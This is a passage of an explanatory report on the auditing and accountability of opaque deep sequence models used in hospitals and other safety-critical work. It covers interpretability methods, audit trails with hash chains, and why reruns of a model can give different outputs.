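# Opaque deep sequence models in safety-critical work: auditing failures, operator trust and accountability

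## Sequence models in safety-critical work and what a failure review must establish

A deep sequence model is a neural network, with many layers or many repeated steps, that reads data in order and produces a score, a forecast or a text. The data might be a patient's pulse and blood pressure through the night, the speech on an emergency call, or the frames from a car's camera. Many of these models advise people in hospitals, dispatch centres, vehicles and aviation. A recommendation is any output that reaches a person as a basis for action, including an alert, a risk score or the absence of an alert. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and acts on it, such as a nurse, a dispatcher, a driver or an air traffic controller. The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

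A wrong recommendation in these settings can kill someone. Afterwards a hospital board, a regulator or a court will want to know why the system produced it, and often nobody can tell them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that in medicine, so far, the software has mostly advised while a human practitioner stays responsible for the patient. It calls this inconsistent with much safety engineering, where the norm is to prove a system safe before deployment and not to count on a person to catch its errors. The report's committee wants manufacturers to supply such proof before broad use, instead of relying on investigations after accidents. Until they do, much depends on the quality of those investigations.

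### Two ways of reading a sequence

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers in it, sometimes billions of them. During training, a program changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of past cases. No programmer writes a rule such as "call the doctor when the pulse passes 130", so nobody can look the rule up later.

A recurrent network reads its data one step at a time. It stores a summary of what it has read in a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates that list with the new data at each step. *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes a recurrent network that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Its input is up to seven days of data, with values for 107 variables each day, including blood tests, vital signs and drugs. The network reads the days in order and then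 gives the probability of kidney injury within the next week. In a seven-day record, information from a blood test on the first day passes through six updates of the hidden state before the network produces that probability. The model works fairly well. At a hospital whose records were not used in the original training, it gave a higher probability to a patient who went on to develop the injury than to one who did not in about 84% of such pairs.

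In a transformer, each position in the sequence draws directly on other positions instead of relying on a single running summary. It does this through attention, which computes how much to take from each position it may read. The last line of a medical record can therefore draw on the second line without the lines between them carrying the information forward. The network repeats this over many layers, so later layers combine information that earlier layers have already mixed. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and today's large language models, which write text a fragment at a time, use it. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) surveys transformers in fields including medicine, autonomous driving, robotics and nuclear science, and describes them as largely "black-box artifacts" whose success has grown faster than anyone's ability to explain or guarantee their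 behaviour.

### Systems in use and on trial

Hospital wards already use DeepCARS, a deep learning system from the South Korean company VUNO. It turns routine vital signs (blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature) into a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. South Korea's drug and device ministry approved it in 2021. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system*, ran it alongside older methods for three months in four hospitals with 55,083 patients. On the pairwise measure above, it reached 87%, against 77% for the National Early Warning Score, a points table that a nurse can add up by hand. About 22% of its alarms led to a clinical intervention, roughly double the rate for the points table. Nearly four in five alarms still led to no intervention, which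 matters to anyone who later asks why a nurse did not respond to one immediately.

It is less certain whether the system saves lives. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed 35,627 ward admissions at one hospital through 2023. The score reached the alert threshold of 95 in 2,906 of them. Among patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of the alert, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the others. But clinicians' responses, rather than random assignment, determined which group a patient was in, and some of the paper's authors work for VUNO. The patients who got a response had higher scores at the time of the alert, so they do not appear to have been at lower risk, but they may still have differed from the others in ways that the statistical adjustment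 missed.

In the same trial, 0.07% of the 32,721 admissions that never reached the threshold ended in a ward arrest. That is about 23 arrests, a third of all those in the study. Arrests without a prior alert should therefore be expected with such a system, even when it works as its makers intended.

The deployer also sets the alert threshold. *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* reports that at another Korean hospital, which has used DeepCARS since November 2023, a score above 91 sends a text message to the attending physician and the nurse station. A patient scoring 93 would trigger an alert there but not under the trial's threshold of 95.

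Hospitals have been acting on these scores for years, but stronger evidence is still on its way. In October 2026 VUNO announced that the protocol for VITAL-MD had been published. The trial will randomly assign whole groups of patients at several hospitals, according to 임 (2026), in *뷰노, AI 심정지 예측 '딥카스' 대규모 무작위 임상 돌입*, a report on the Korean news site Newsway. The same month, the newspaper Edaily reported that in November the government would deliver its first assessment of medical AI that hospitals had been using under temporary permission. The result decides whether public insurance covers a product or its use under that permission ends, as 이데일리's *[AI헬스케어] 첫 신의료기술 평가 결과 나온다…뷰노·에이아이트릭스 '촉각'* (2026) explains.

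DeepiCARS, a related product for intensive care, is already approved and predicts cardiac arrest within 12 hours. It combines a recurrent network with gradient boosting, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* tested it on the stored records of 30,487 admissions at a second hospital and reports 96% on the pairwise measure. But more than three quarters of the events counted as arrests were deaths without any attempt at resuscitation. For arrests in which staff attempted resuscitation, the figure is 87%.

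Designers of clinical systems must also decide how much to let a language model decide. In September 2026 the US health research agency ARPA-H selected the company Atman Health to build a system for managing heart-failure drugs. Under the company's plan, described in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026), a language model will read the records and talk with patients, while a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria makes every clinical decision and records the logic behind it. The chief executive says this is because no one can permit a language model to act alone on "reasoning nobody can examine". The company has chosen the slower route of writing rules by hand because it expects cardiologists and regulators to ask for reasons. The product is at an early stage, and the company aims to apply for US marketing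 authorisation within 24 months, after a study in which the system runs in the background at a single hospital.

### What accountability is

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, an inspectorate, a professional body or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. This definition is narrower than the common use of the word to mean openness or good behaviour, and it fits a failure review well.

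Each part of the definition excludes something. A company that publishes technical documents for anyone to read is transparent, but Bovens does not count this as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine the documents. A company that answers questions as a courtesy, and may stop when it likes, is not accountable either, because it has no obligation to answer. And if a bad answer can have no consequences, the exchange only supplies information. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later paper by Bovens, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in a conscientious official, which a hospital can have in plenty even when the mechanism is absent.

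An explanation of the model's output is therefore only one of the things a forum may need. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes accountability as a relationship and "not a property of an explanation alone". A correct account of how a network reached a score may leave nobody answerable for deploying the network on the ward. A hospital can also fully justify its choice of system, its testing and its staffing even when nobody can explain a particular score.

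Removing one part of a system at a time can miss parts that contributed to a failure. Li and colleagues ask why a film recommender that draws on nine search routines left *Mary Poppins* out of one user's top ten. Switching off one routine changed nothing. Switching off three others also left the film out, but when the first routine was switched off as well, the film came in at sixth place. The first routine had therefore contributed to the exclusion, and a test that removed one routine at a time would have missed this. Across three datasets, such tests found at most 7.45% of the contributions that the fuller method found. A hospital ward also has overlapping parts, such as a model, a threshold, a staffing plan and a nurse, so what reviewers identify as the cause of a failure depends on which of these they imagine changing.

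Blame comes later, if at all, because blaming someone means judging that they fell short of a standard that applied to them, and a person can help cause a death without doing so. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists a forum's tasks in order: establish facts, assign causality and responsibility, apply standards to the conduct and the reasons given, and have the means to sanction. A forum that does all this may well approve of what the actor did.

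An accountability gap exists when no party is both able and required to give an adequate account of a harm, or when the wrong party is required to give it. Philosophers dispute whether AI creates new gaps in moral responsibility. A practical gap arises when the people whom a forum can summon do not understand the system and those who understand it best have no duty to appear, however that dispute is resolved.

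### Where opacity comes from

A model is opaque when there is no understandable explanation of why it produced a given output. In a 2016 article, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The distinction is useful because each source calls for a different remedy.

One source of opacity is secrecy. A company may hide its code and data to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. A court or a regulator can remove this part of the problem by ordering disclosure. Another source is lack of technical skill, as when doctors and lawyers have the documents but cannot understand them. Training them or hiring an expert helps.

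Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the nature of the model itself, and neither disclosure nor expertise removes it. Training adjusts a very large number of values together to fit the data, and nothing makes the result match the steps of human reasoning. In Burrell's example of a network that recognises handwritten digits, the internal units do not divide the task as a person would, by looking for a horizontal bar in a 7 or a closed loop in an 8. An expert with full access can inspect every value and still be unable to explain why the model produced a particular output. In practice the three sources overlap, and a provider may find it convenient to blame the model's mathematics for what is actually secrecy.

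### An invented case

The following case is invented. On a general ward, a sequence model scores each patient's risk of serious deterioration, with an alert threshold of 0.20. At 02:00 it scores one patient 0.18 and recommends routine observation. The nurse follows the recommendation, and at 05:30 the patient collapses.

It isn't yet clear that the model was wrong. If a score of 0.18 is an accurate probability, then 18 of every 100 patients with that score will deteriorate, and this patient was one of them. The threshold, which people chose, would then explain the lack of an alert at least as well as the network does. Real scores are not always accurate probabilities. For DeepCARS, Cho and colleagues measured an average error of 0.181 between estimated probabilities and outcomes. A review panel would have to settle whether the model was wrong, along with six more specific questions.

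1. Which input and which model version produced the score? The patient's chart may differ from what entered the model. DeepCARS, for instance, fills in a missing vital sign with the last recorded value, so a score at 02:00 can rest partly on a temperature from the evening before.

2. Would the model do the same again? If the same readings now give 0.23, something besides the patient's condition affected the result, and the panel has to find out what.

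3. What drove the score? Perhaps a falling blood pressure pushed it up while a normal temperature held it just under the threshold.

4. Are the reasons offered true? A phrase on the screen such as "breathing rate stable" can be correct about the patient and still have had no part in the calculation.

5. Could the nurse have known better and acted? This depends on what was visible at the bedside, and on automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence. It also depends on whether anyone would have come. In the trial by Park and colleagues, the hospital's rapid response team worked from 07:00 to 18:00 on weekdays.

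6. Who must answer, and to whom? The candidates include the nurse, the hospital that put the model on the ward and the company that trained it. The nurse is the easiest of them to call into the room, and probably had no say over the model or the threshold.

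## Why the model's internal computation does not show its reasons

The National Early Warning Score, which DeepCARS outperformed, gives points for each vital sign outside its normal range. Under the current British version, a patient might score as follows.

| Reading | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, breathing air | 95% | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 1 |
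| Pulse | 88 | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.0 °C | 0 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |

The patient's total is 4, one point short of the total that calls for an urgent review by a clinician. A reviewer can see that the breathing rate supplied half of the total, and that a pulse of 91 instead of 88 would have added the missing point. If a nurse mistyped the breathing rate and the true figure was 18, the total should have been 2. The reviewer can also dispute the table, for example by asking why 22 breaths a minute earn two points and not three.

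The sequence model that gave the invented patient 0.18 has no such table.

### What a recurrent network keeps of the past

A basic recurrent network updates its hidden state with one equation:

$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$

Here $x_t$ is the list of new readings at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step. $W$ and $U$ are grids of numbers that stay fixed after training and are the same at every step. The function $f$ usually squeezes each result into a range such as −1 to 1. After the last step, a further calculation turns the hidden state into a risk score.

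A reviewer cannot work out from the final hidden state alone which readings produced it, because different readings can lead to the same state. For a simple example, suppose the state is a single number, leave out $f$, and use the rule $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + 0.5x_t$, starting from $h_0 = 0$. If one patient's readings are 1, 0, 0, the state goes 0.5, 0.45, 0.405. If another's are 0, 0.9, 0, it goes 0, 0.45, 0.405. The first patient had a large abnormal reading early on and the second had a slightly smaller one later, but both end at 0.405. Every later state depends on the past only through this number, so the two patients will get identical scores as long as their new readings match.

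A model's hidden state contains many numbers, so it can distinguish many input histories. But training preserves a difference between two histories only as far as it helps prediction, so the state may not retain a difference that matters to a review panel.

If the panel also has the original readings, it can calculate each one's exact share of the final state, at least in this toy case, because the final state equals $0.405x_1 + 0.45x_2 + 0.5x_3$. This no longer works when the function $f$ is included. Suppose $f$ caps the state at 1, and either of two abnormal readings would be enough on its own to reach the cap. Removing only one of them changes nothing, as with the film recommender, so there is no single correct figure for what each contributed.

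Many networks also have gates. The best-known design, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state, and updates each number by $c_t = k_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t$. Here $g_t$ is the new content, the gate $i_t$ sets how much of it to add, and the gate $k_t$ (usually called the forget gate) sets how much of the old content to keep. Another gate controls how much of the cell state passes into $h_t$. All the gates lie between 0 and 1. After six updates, about 53% of a first-day value remains if the forget gate stays at 0.9, but less than 2% remains if it stays at 0.5.

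The gates are useful because they let the network retain an important reading for a long time, but they also make its output harder for a reviewer to explain. The network computes the gates from the current readings and the previous state, so the weight of Monday's fever may depend on Thursday's blood pressure. In the points table, by contrast, a pulse of 95 earns one point whatever else is on the chart.

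### What attention mixes together

A transformer has no single running summary, which might seem to make the reviewer's job easier. For each position in the sequence it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then combines them as follows:

$\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all positions, stacked into grids. The product $QK^T$ gives a score for every pair of positions, which is high when one position's query fits the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing with that length. The softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each position then receives the average of the values, weighted by its own set of weights.

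In a single attention step, a reviewer can see how much each position took from every other position. But each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values, and each layer works on the output of the layer below. Suppose the 01:00 position already contains information from the 23:00 temperature. If a later layer gives the 01:00 position a weight of 0.6, a reviewer cannot tell from that weight whether the 01:00 blood pressure or the 23:00 temperature mattered.

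Information can take thousands of routes through even a small model. One of the intensive-care models that Yeo, Kang and colleagues examine in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) has four layers of eight attention heads. At each layer, a piece of information can pass through any one of the eight heads or skip them all, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 routes, not counting the positions it may visit. Mondal and Jagtap describe how attention weights become more even in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular inputs. The dispute about reason codes concerns a separate question, whether the weights can still serve as an explanation.

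### One unit, several concepts

The numbers would be easier to read if each one stood for something, such as "low blood pressure" or "infection", and sometimes one does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, reports that researchers in the mid-2010s inspected recurrent networks unit by unit and found some units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

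Most units do not stand for a single concept. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described distributed representations, in which many units together represent a concept and each unit takes part in representing many concepts. A network can also represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network with two units represents low blood pressure as (1, 0), infection as (0, 1) and recent surgery as (0.7, 0.7). If a reviewer finds the values (0.7, 0.7), those values could mean recent surgery, or moderate degrees of both low blood pressure and infection. The network can still work well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

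Neurons, attention heads and even whole layers often do not correspond to single understandable computations, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). In the small language model they studied, the meaningful pieces of an attention layer typically spanned several heads.

A panel could therefore print out every number behind the 0.18 and check every multiplication, but the printout would not include a statement such as "the falling blood pressure counted for little because the patient had just taken a sedative". A doctor could compare that statement with the chart and with good practice, but nobody can compare several million multiplications with them.

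### Recovering concepts from clinical models

Researchers have made progress in translating a model's internal numbers into concepts. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct those numbers as closely as possible by combining only a few entries at a time from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one concept.

Yeo and colleagues built a version for hospital data. They applied it to five models that predict death, readmission or a long stay from the first 48 hours of intensive care, without changing the models. Their dictionary has 1,280 entries, each combining a small set of clinical variables with up to four periods in which it is active. A separate selector picks the entries that matter most for each patient's prediction. One entry, for example, combines rising creatinine and urea in the blood with falling urine output, a pattern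 a doctor would recognise as failing kidneys. Patients for whom this entry was active had about five times the odds of death of other patients.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what caused the output. To test this, the researchers replaced each of the readings that the method ranked highest with the same patient's nearest other reading of the same kind, and measured how much the prediction changed. On a standard transformer, the average change was 0.086, compared with 0.063 for the best competing method and 0.002 for readings picked at random. The method produced the largest change on four of the five models. On the fifth, the change was 0.016, compared with 0.071 for a competing method, apparently because that model does not keep the information about different variables separate enough.

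Four experienced clinicians then rated 30 of the dictionary's labels, which a language model had written. Their average ratings ran from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, but they agreed only weakly about which labels deserved high marks. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.11 to 0.47, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings also don't show whether the model uses the concepts well, because the clinicians were judging whether each label suited the data in front of them.

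Some entries in the chart would trouble a review panel. An entry for severe acidosis includes a type of insulin, perhaps because diabetic patients often have acidosis, or perhaps by accident. An entry for stable circulation gives weight to a blood test for heart failure that none of the example patients had received. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model may have inferred something about the missing result from other readings, but reviewers cannot check this from the chart.

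The numbers that the dictionary rebuilds also have a cosine similarity of only 0.83 to 0.91 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction, so roughly 17% to 31% of the originals' squared size is unaccounted for. The missing part may be irrelevant to a particular patient's score or may have determined it.

The method can also produce more than one dictionary. When the researchers retrained the whole method from a different random start, 77% of the matched entries still shared at least two of their three main variables. But how strongly matched entries responded to the same patients correlated at only 0.41. Two experts who each trained a dictionary on the same hospital model could therefore agree on most of the entries and still give a coroner different accounts of one patient.

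### Tracing circuits in language models

For language models, researchers also try to trace how one concept leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers there train a replacement for the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. The replacement consists of "features", units that are rarely active and often match a recognisable concept. The researchers then draw a graph of which features influenced which others in producing a particular output.

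The method's best-known medical example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, abdominal pain and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". The researchers found active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word was not in the prompt. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure features. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disorders, which the model had also represented as a possibility.

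That is close to what a review panel would want: an intermediate step, the evidence behind it, and an experiment showing that the step affected the output. But it was a textbook case. Another prompt described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, which suggest heart failure. The model sensibly proposed asking about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed heart failure against a heart attack or reached the question some other way. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph covers only a small fraction of the model's computation.

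How much the replacement model misses depends on what one measures. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues on a smaller model, the replacement predicted the same next token (a word or fragment of one) as the original in 50% of cases. They left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, which made the test harder. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports 98.7% agreement for a small model in its 2026 experiments, on a much narrower set of prompts. Even when the two models agree on the output, they may have computed it differently.

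More recent tools explain more of a model's computation, but still not all of it. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained replacements for parts of a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their best version left 27% of the variation in the replaced parts unexplained, compared with 32% for the method then common. The replacements did worst in the middle layers, where a simpler version of their method left more than 40% unexplained and the best version lowered this by less than two percentage points.

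To study a single output, researchers add back whatever the replacement misses as "error nodes", so that the total is exact. Nobody can interpret these nodes, yet removing them from circuits built from sparse autoencoders severely disrupts the model, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they show what information moved from one position to another but not why. If a model used the admission note and ignored a later blood test, the graph would not explain the reason.

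Bushnaq and colleagues try to avoid some of these problems by splitting up the network's own adjustable numbers instead of building a replacement. They check that the pieces a given output does not need can be removed in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage. They also used their findings to edit the model by hand, and the edits had the results they expected. Their model had 67 million of these numbers, less than a hundredth of the 8 billion above.

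Lindsey and colleagues say their method is not ready for safety audits. Finding no problem would be only modest evidence that none existed, because the method could easily have missed the relevant part of the computation. Likewise, in a failure review, a traced circuit that passes an experimental test can support a finding about what happened, but a graph that reveals no problem doesn't rule one out. Most of this work also concerns transformers, and Barez and colleagues list applying it to other designs as an open problem, so it may not help a hospital that uses a recurrent network.

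### Using a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that designers should stop trying to explain opaque models and instead build ones that people can follow from input to output, such as a short points table, a list of rules, or a sum in which each variable has its own visible curve. She reasons that an explanation produced by a second model must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original.

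Rudin argues that readable models, which are usually criticized as less accurate, often lose a negligible amount of accuracy when the data consist of meaningful variables, as hospital records mostly do. In a well-known supporting case from 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a readable sum of curves, which did at least as well as a random forest, a less readable method that combines many decision trees. Patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk because hospitals had been treating them more intensively. The curves let doctors see this dangerous error and remove it.

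The evidence from the hospital systems is less direct. DeepCARS beat the National Early Warning Score by ten points on the pairwise measure, but this probably overstates how much performance a readable model gives up, because nobody had fitted that score's points table to the patients in the study. *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* compares its recurrent network for kidney injury with a gradient boosting model trained on the same patients. At the second hospital, the recurrent network led by two points on the same measure, or by one point for more severe injury. Gradient boosting is no more readable than a recurrent network, so this does not show how much performance would be lost under Rudin's proposal. It does suggest that a sequence model may gain little over a simpler design on data of this kind. The evidence still lacks a comparison between the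 sequence model that a hospital plans to buy and a readable model carefully fitted to the same records.

Rudin's case is much weaker for speech, video and free text. A points table needs variables such as "pulse", but a recording of an emergency call is a series of sound pressures. A neural network has to turn the recording into words or other variables first, and that network is also opaque. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain a decision by showing similar parts of stored examples, but a neural network still calculates the similarity.

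Rudin's argument applies to the hypothetical ward because its model reads vital signs. The panel can therefore fairly ask the hospital how much accuracy it gained by using the model instead of a table that the nurse could have checked.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London rejects the demand for explanations. He points out that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still unclear how lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. Careful testing justifies the use of such treatments, whereas plausible explanations have often misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, reasoning that such heartbeats lead to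 sudden death. A randomised trial then found that the drugs it tested increased deaths.

This is a strong argument when deciding whether to use a model, but it helps much less after a death. A hospital choosing between a well-tested opaque model and a readable one with no good evidence behind it should normally choose the opaque one.

A model could have the same average reliability at two hospitals, missing 30 of every 1,000 patients who deteriorate, but for different reasons. At the first hospital, all 30 had normal readings until the last hour, and no system could have caught them. At the second, this was true of 20, and the model missed the other 10 because a monitor was sending blood pressure to the wrong field. The second hospital could fix that fault within the day, and the families of those 10 patients would have good reason to complain.

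London's comparison with drugs can partly address this. When a patient dies after taking a well-tested drug, investigators check the dose, the batch and the other medicines, and they rarely need to know how the drug works. A panel can similarly check the inputs and the software version, change a reading to see how the score responds, and test the model on similar patients. The panel can learn a good deal about a failure this way, even though the network remains opaque. But these checks may not show whether the model handled this patient's combination of readings badly, or reasonably but with bad luck. Average reliability can't settle that if similar cases are too rare to count.

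Defenders of opaque models also suspect a double standard. John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), argue that it is unfair to ask a machine for an account of its internal computation when nobody asks doctors or judges what their neurons did. The reasons people give can also be wrong. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right and gave its quality as the reason.

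The reasons people give are poor evidence of what goes on in their brains, but a review panel also uses them for other purposes. If a nurse says "I thought the breathing had settled", the panel can check that claim against the notes, put it to colleagues and judge it by professional standards, and the nurse has to answer for it. A network can't answer for anything, but the hospital and the company can, so the fair comparison is between the nurse's account of a decision and the hospital's and company's account of why they relied on this model for patients like this one.

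Unlike a nurse's mistaken habit, which affects only that nurse's patients, a flaw in a network recurs wherever hospitals run the same version. A panel that attributes one missed patient to bad luck may therefore leave the flaw in place on every other ward.

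## Audit trails: recording a recommendation and running it again

By the time a review panel meets, the invented patient's score of 0.18 is weeks old. Staff have added to the chart, the company may have updated the model, and the hospital may have changed the alert threshold. The panel can reconstruct what happened that night only if the system saved the chart data, model version and threshold as they were at 02:00.

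An audit trail is a time-stamped record of inputs, versions, outputs, human actions and approvals, built so that nobody can change it later without leaving a trace. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from primary care. A language model drafts visit notes and follow-up plans, and some months later the safety office notices that follow-up for abnormal test results is often late. To find out whether the model contributed, the office needs to know which version drafted each note, with which instructions and settings, and how often doctors accepted a draft almost unchanged. It also needs to know who approved extending the system beyond its pilot group. In many organisations this information is spread over supplier documents, configuration files and emails.

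### What to record

For a single score on the invented ward, a full record would look something like this.

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input as the model received it | Breathing rate 22 at 01:55; no temperature; blood test not back yet | Reviewers rely on the chart, which has changed since |
| Preprocessing | System fills in a temperature of 37.0 from 20:00 | An old reading looks like a new one |
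| Model version and configuration | Hash of the model file; threshold 0.20 | Reviewers may test a different model |
| Retrieved text | None here; for a language model, the guideline passage it read | The guideline may have changed |
| Hidden state or context | State carried over from the 01:00 reading | Reviewers cannot restart the model from that point |
| Output | 0.1804 | Nobody can tell how close the score came to the threshold |
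| Screen | "Routine observation", displayed at 02:00:04 | Reviewers don't know what the nurse could see |
| Operator's action | Nurse opens the page at 02:06 and confirms | Reviewers must rely on memory |
| Approvals | Names of those who approved this version and threshold, with the test results they had | Only the nurse's decision is on file |

When data arrive late, the record should store both the time of the sample and the time the result reached the model. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 01:10 and the laboratory releases the result at 02:20. The chart files the result under 01:10, so a reviewer may wrongly conclude that the model failed to use it for a recommendation made before 02:20.

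The system also has to record the times when it raised no alert. A log that stores only alerts would have no entry for this patient, even though the nurse relied on the absence of an alert.

A language model's context is everything it receives before it answers, including text the user never sees. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on different machines and found that one model's standard template inserts the current date into its instructions. Test runs that continued past midnight therefore gave the model a different input, which produced apparent differences between machines of up to 37.6% where there would otherwise have been none. A hospital that stored only the doctor's question could not discover that the input had changed in this way.

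A record can also be wrong without anyone tampering with it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined the logs of nearly 3,000 test runs in which language models handled simulated financial cases using software tools. For one company's models, the logs listed a randomness setting of zero that the software had never sent. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, such as "investigate", which the logs did not distinguish from a decision by the model. A review panel using such logs might try to explain a decision that the model never made.

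### Hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to construct a second file that produces the same string. In a hash chain, each record is hashed together with the previous record's hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier records.

A toy version shows how this exposes tampering. Let each record $r_n$ be a number, and compute its hash by

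$F_n = (7F_{n-1} + r_n) \bmod 100$

where "mod 100" means keeping only the last two digits, and $F_0 = 0$. For the records 18, 23 and 31, the hashes are 18, 49 and 74. If someone later changes the first record from 18 to 21, the hashes become 21, 70 and 21. Anyone who wrote down the original final hash of 74 can tell that something in the log has changed, without having kept a copy of the log. In this toy version a forger could easily adjust another record to get back to 74, but with a real hash function that is not feasible.

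The protection depends on someone else holding a hash. A hospital or company that controls its own log can alter an old record and recompute all the later hashes, so that the chain still looks consistent. It can also delete the most recent records, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. To guard against this, the organisation can send its latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, every hour or every day. It then can't change any record made before the last hash it sent without being caught.

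Hashes do not improve the quality of the data entered in the log. If a monitor sends blood pressure to the wrong field, the hash chain will preserve the error. Khatchadourian also points out that a hash can show that data changed, but explaining the change requires the data themselves.

### Which evidence disappears first

Some of this evidence lasts less than a second unless the system saves it. Investigators of ordinary computer crime copy a machine's memory before its disks, because memory is lost first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a similar order for collecting evidence from AI systems.

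Activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output, disappear first. They sit in the chip's memory, where the next calculation may overwrite them. The same can happen to the key-value cache, in which a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The assembled context is next, and is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it. Network traffic and the server's working memory follow. Logs last longer, if logging is switched on. A store of reference documents also survives, but its contents change as staff update it. The trained model and its training data are the most stable.

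This order disadvantages the organisation that first notices the harm. The provider usually holds the evidence that lasts longest and often explains the most, while the hospital can save the short-lived evidence only if it arranged to do so before anything went wrong.

Losing the activations matters less if the panel can rerun the same model on the same input, because the rerun will produce them again. The panel could then apply the methods for finding concepts and circuits inside a network to the new activations. But this is safe only if the rerun repeats the original calculation, and it often does not.

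### Why a rerun can give a different answer

A language model normally picks each next token partly at random. When its temperature setting is zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, describes a test in which a large language model was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

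The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

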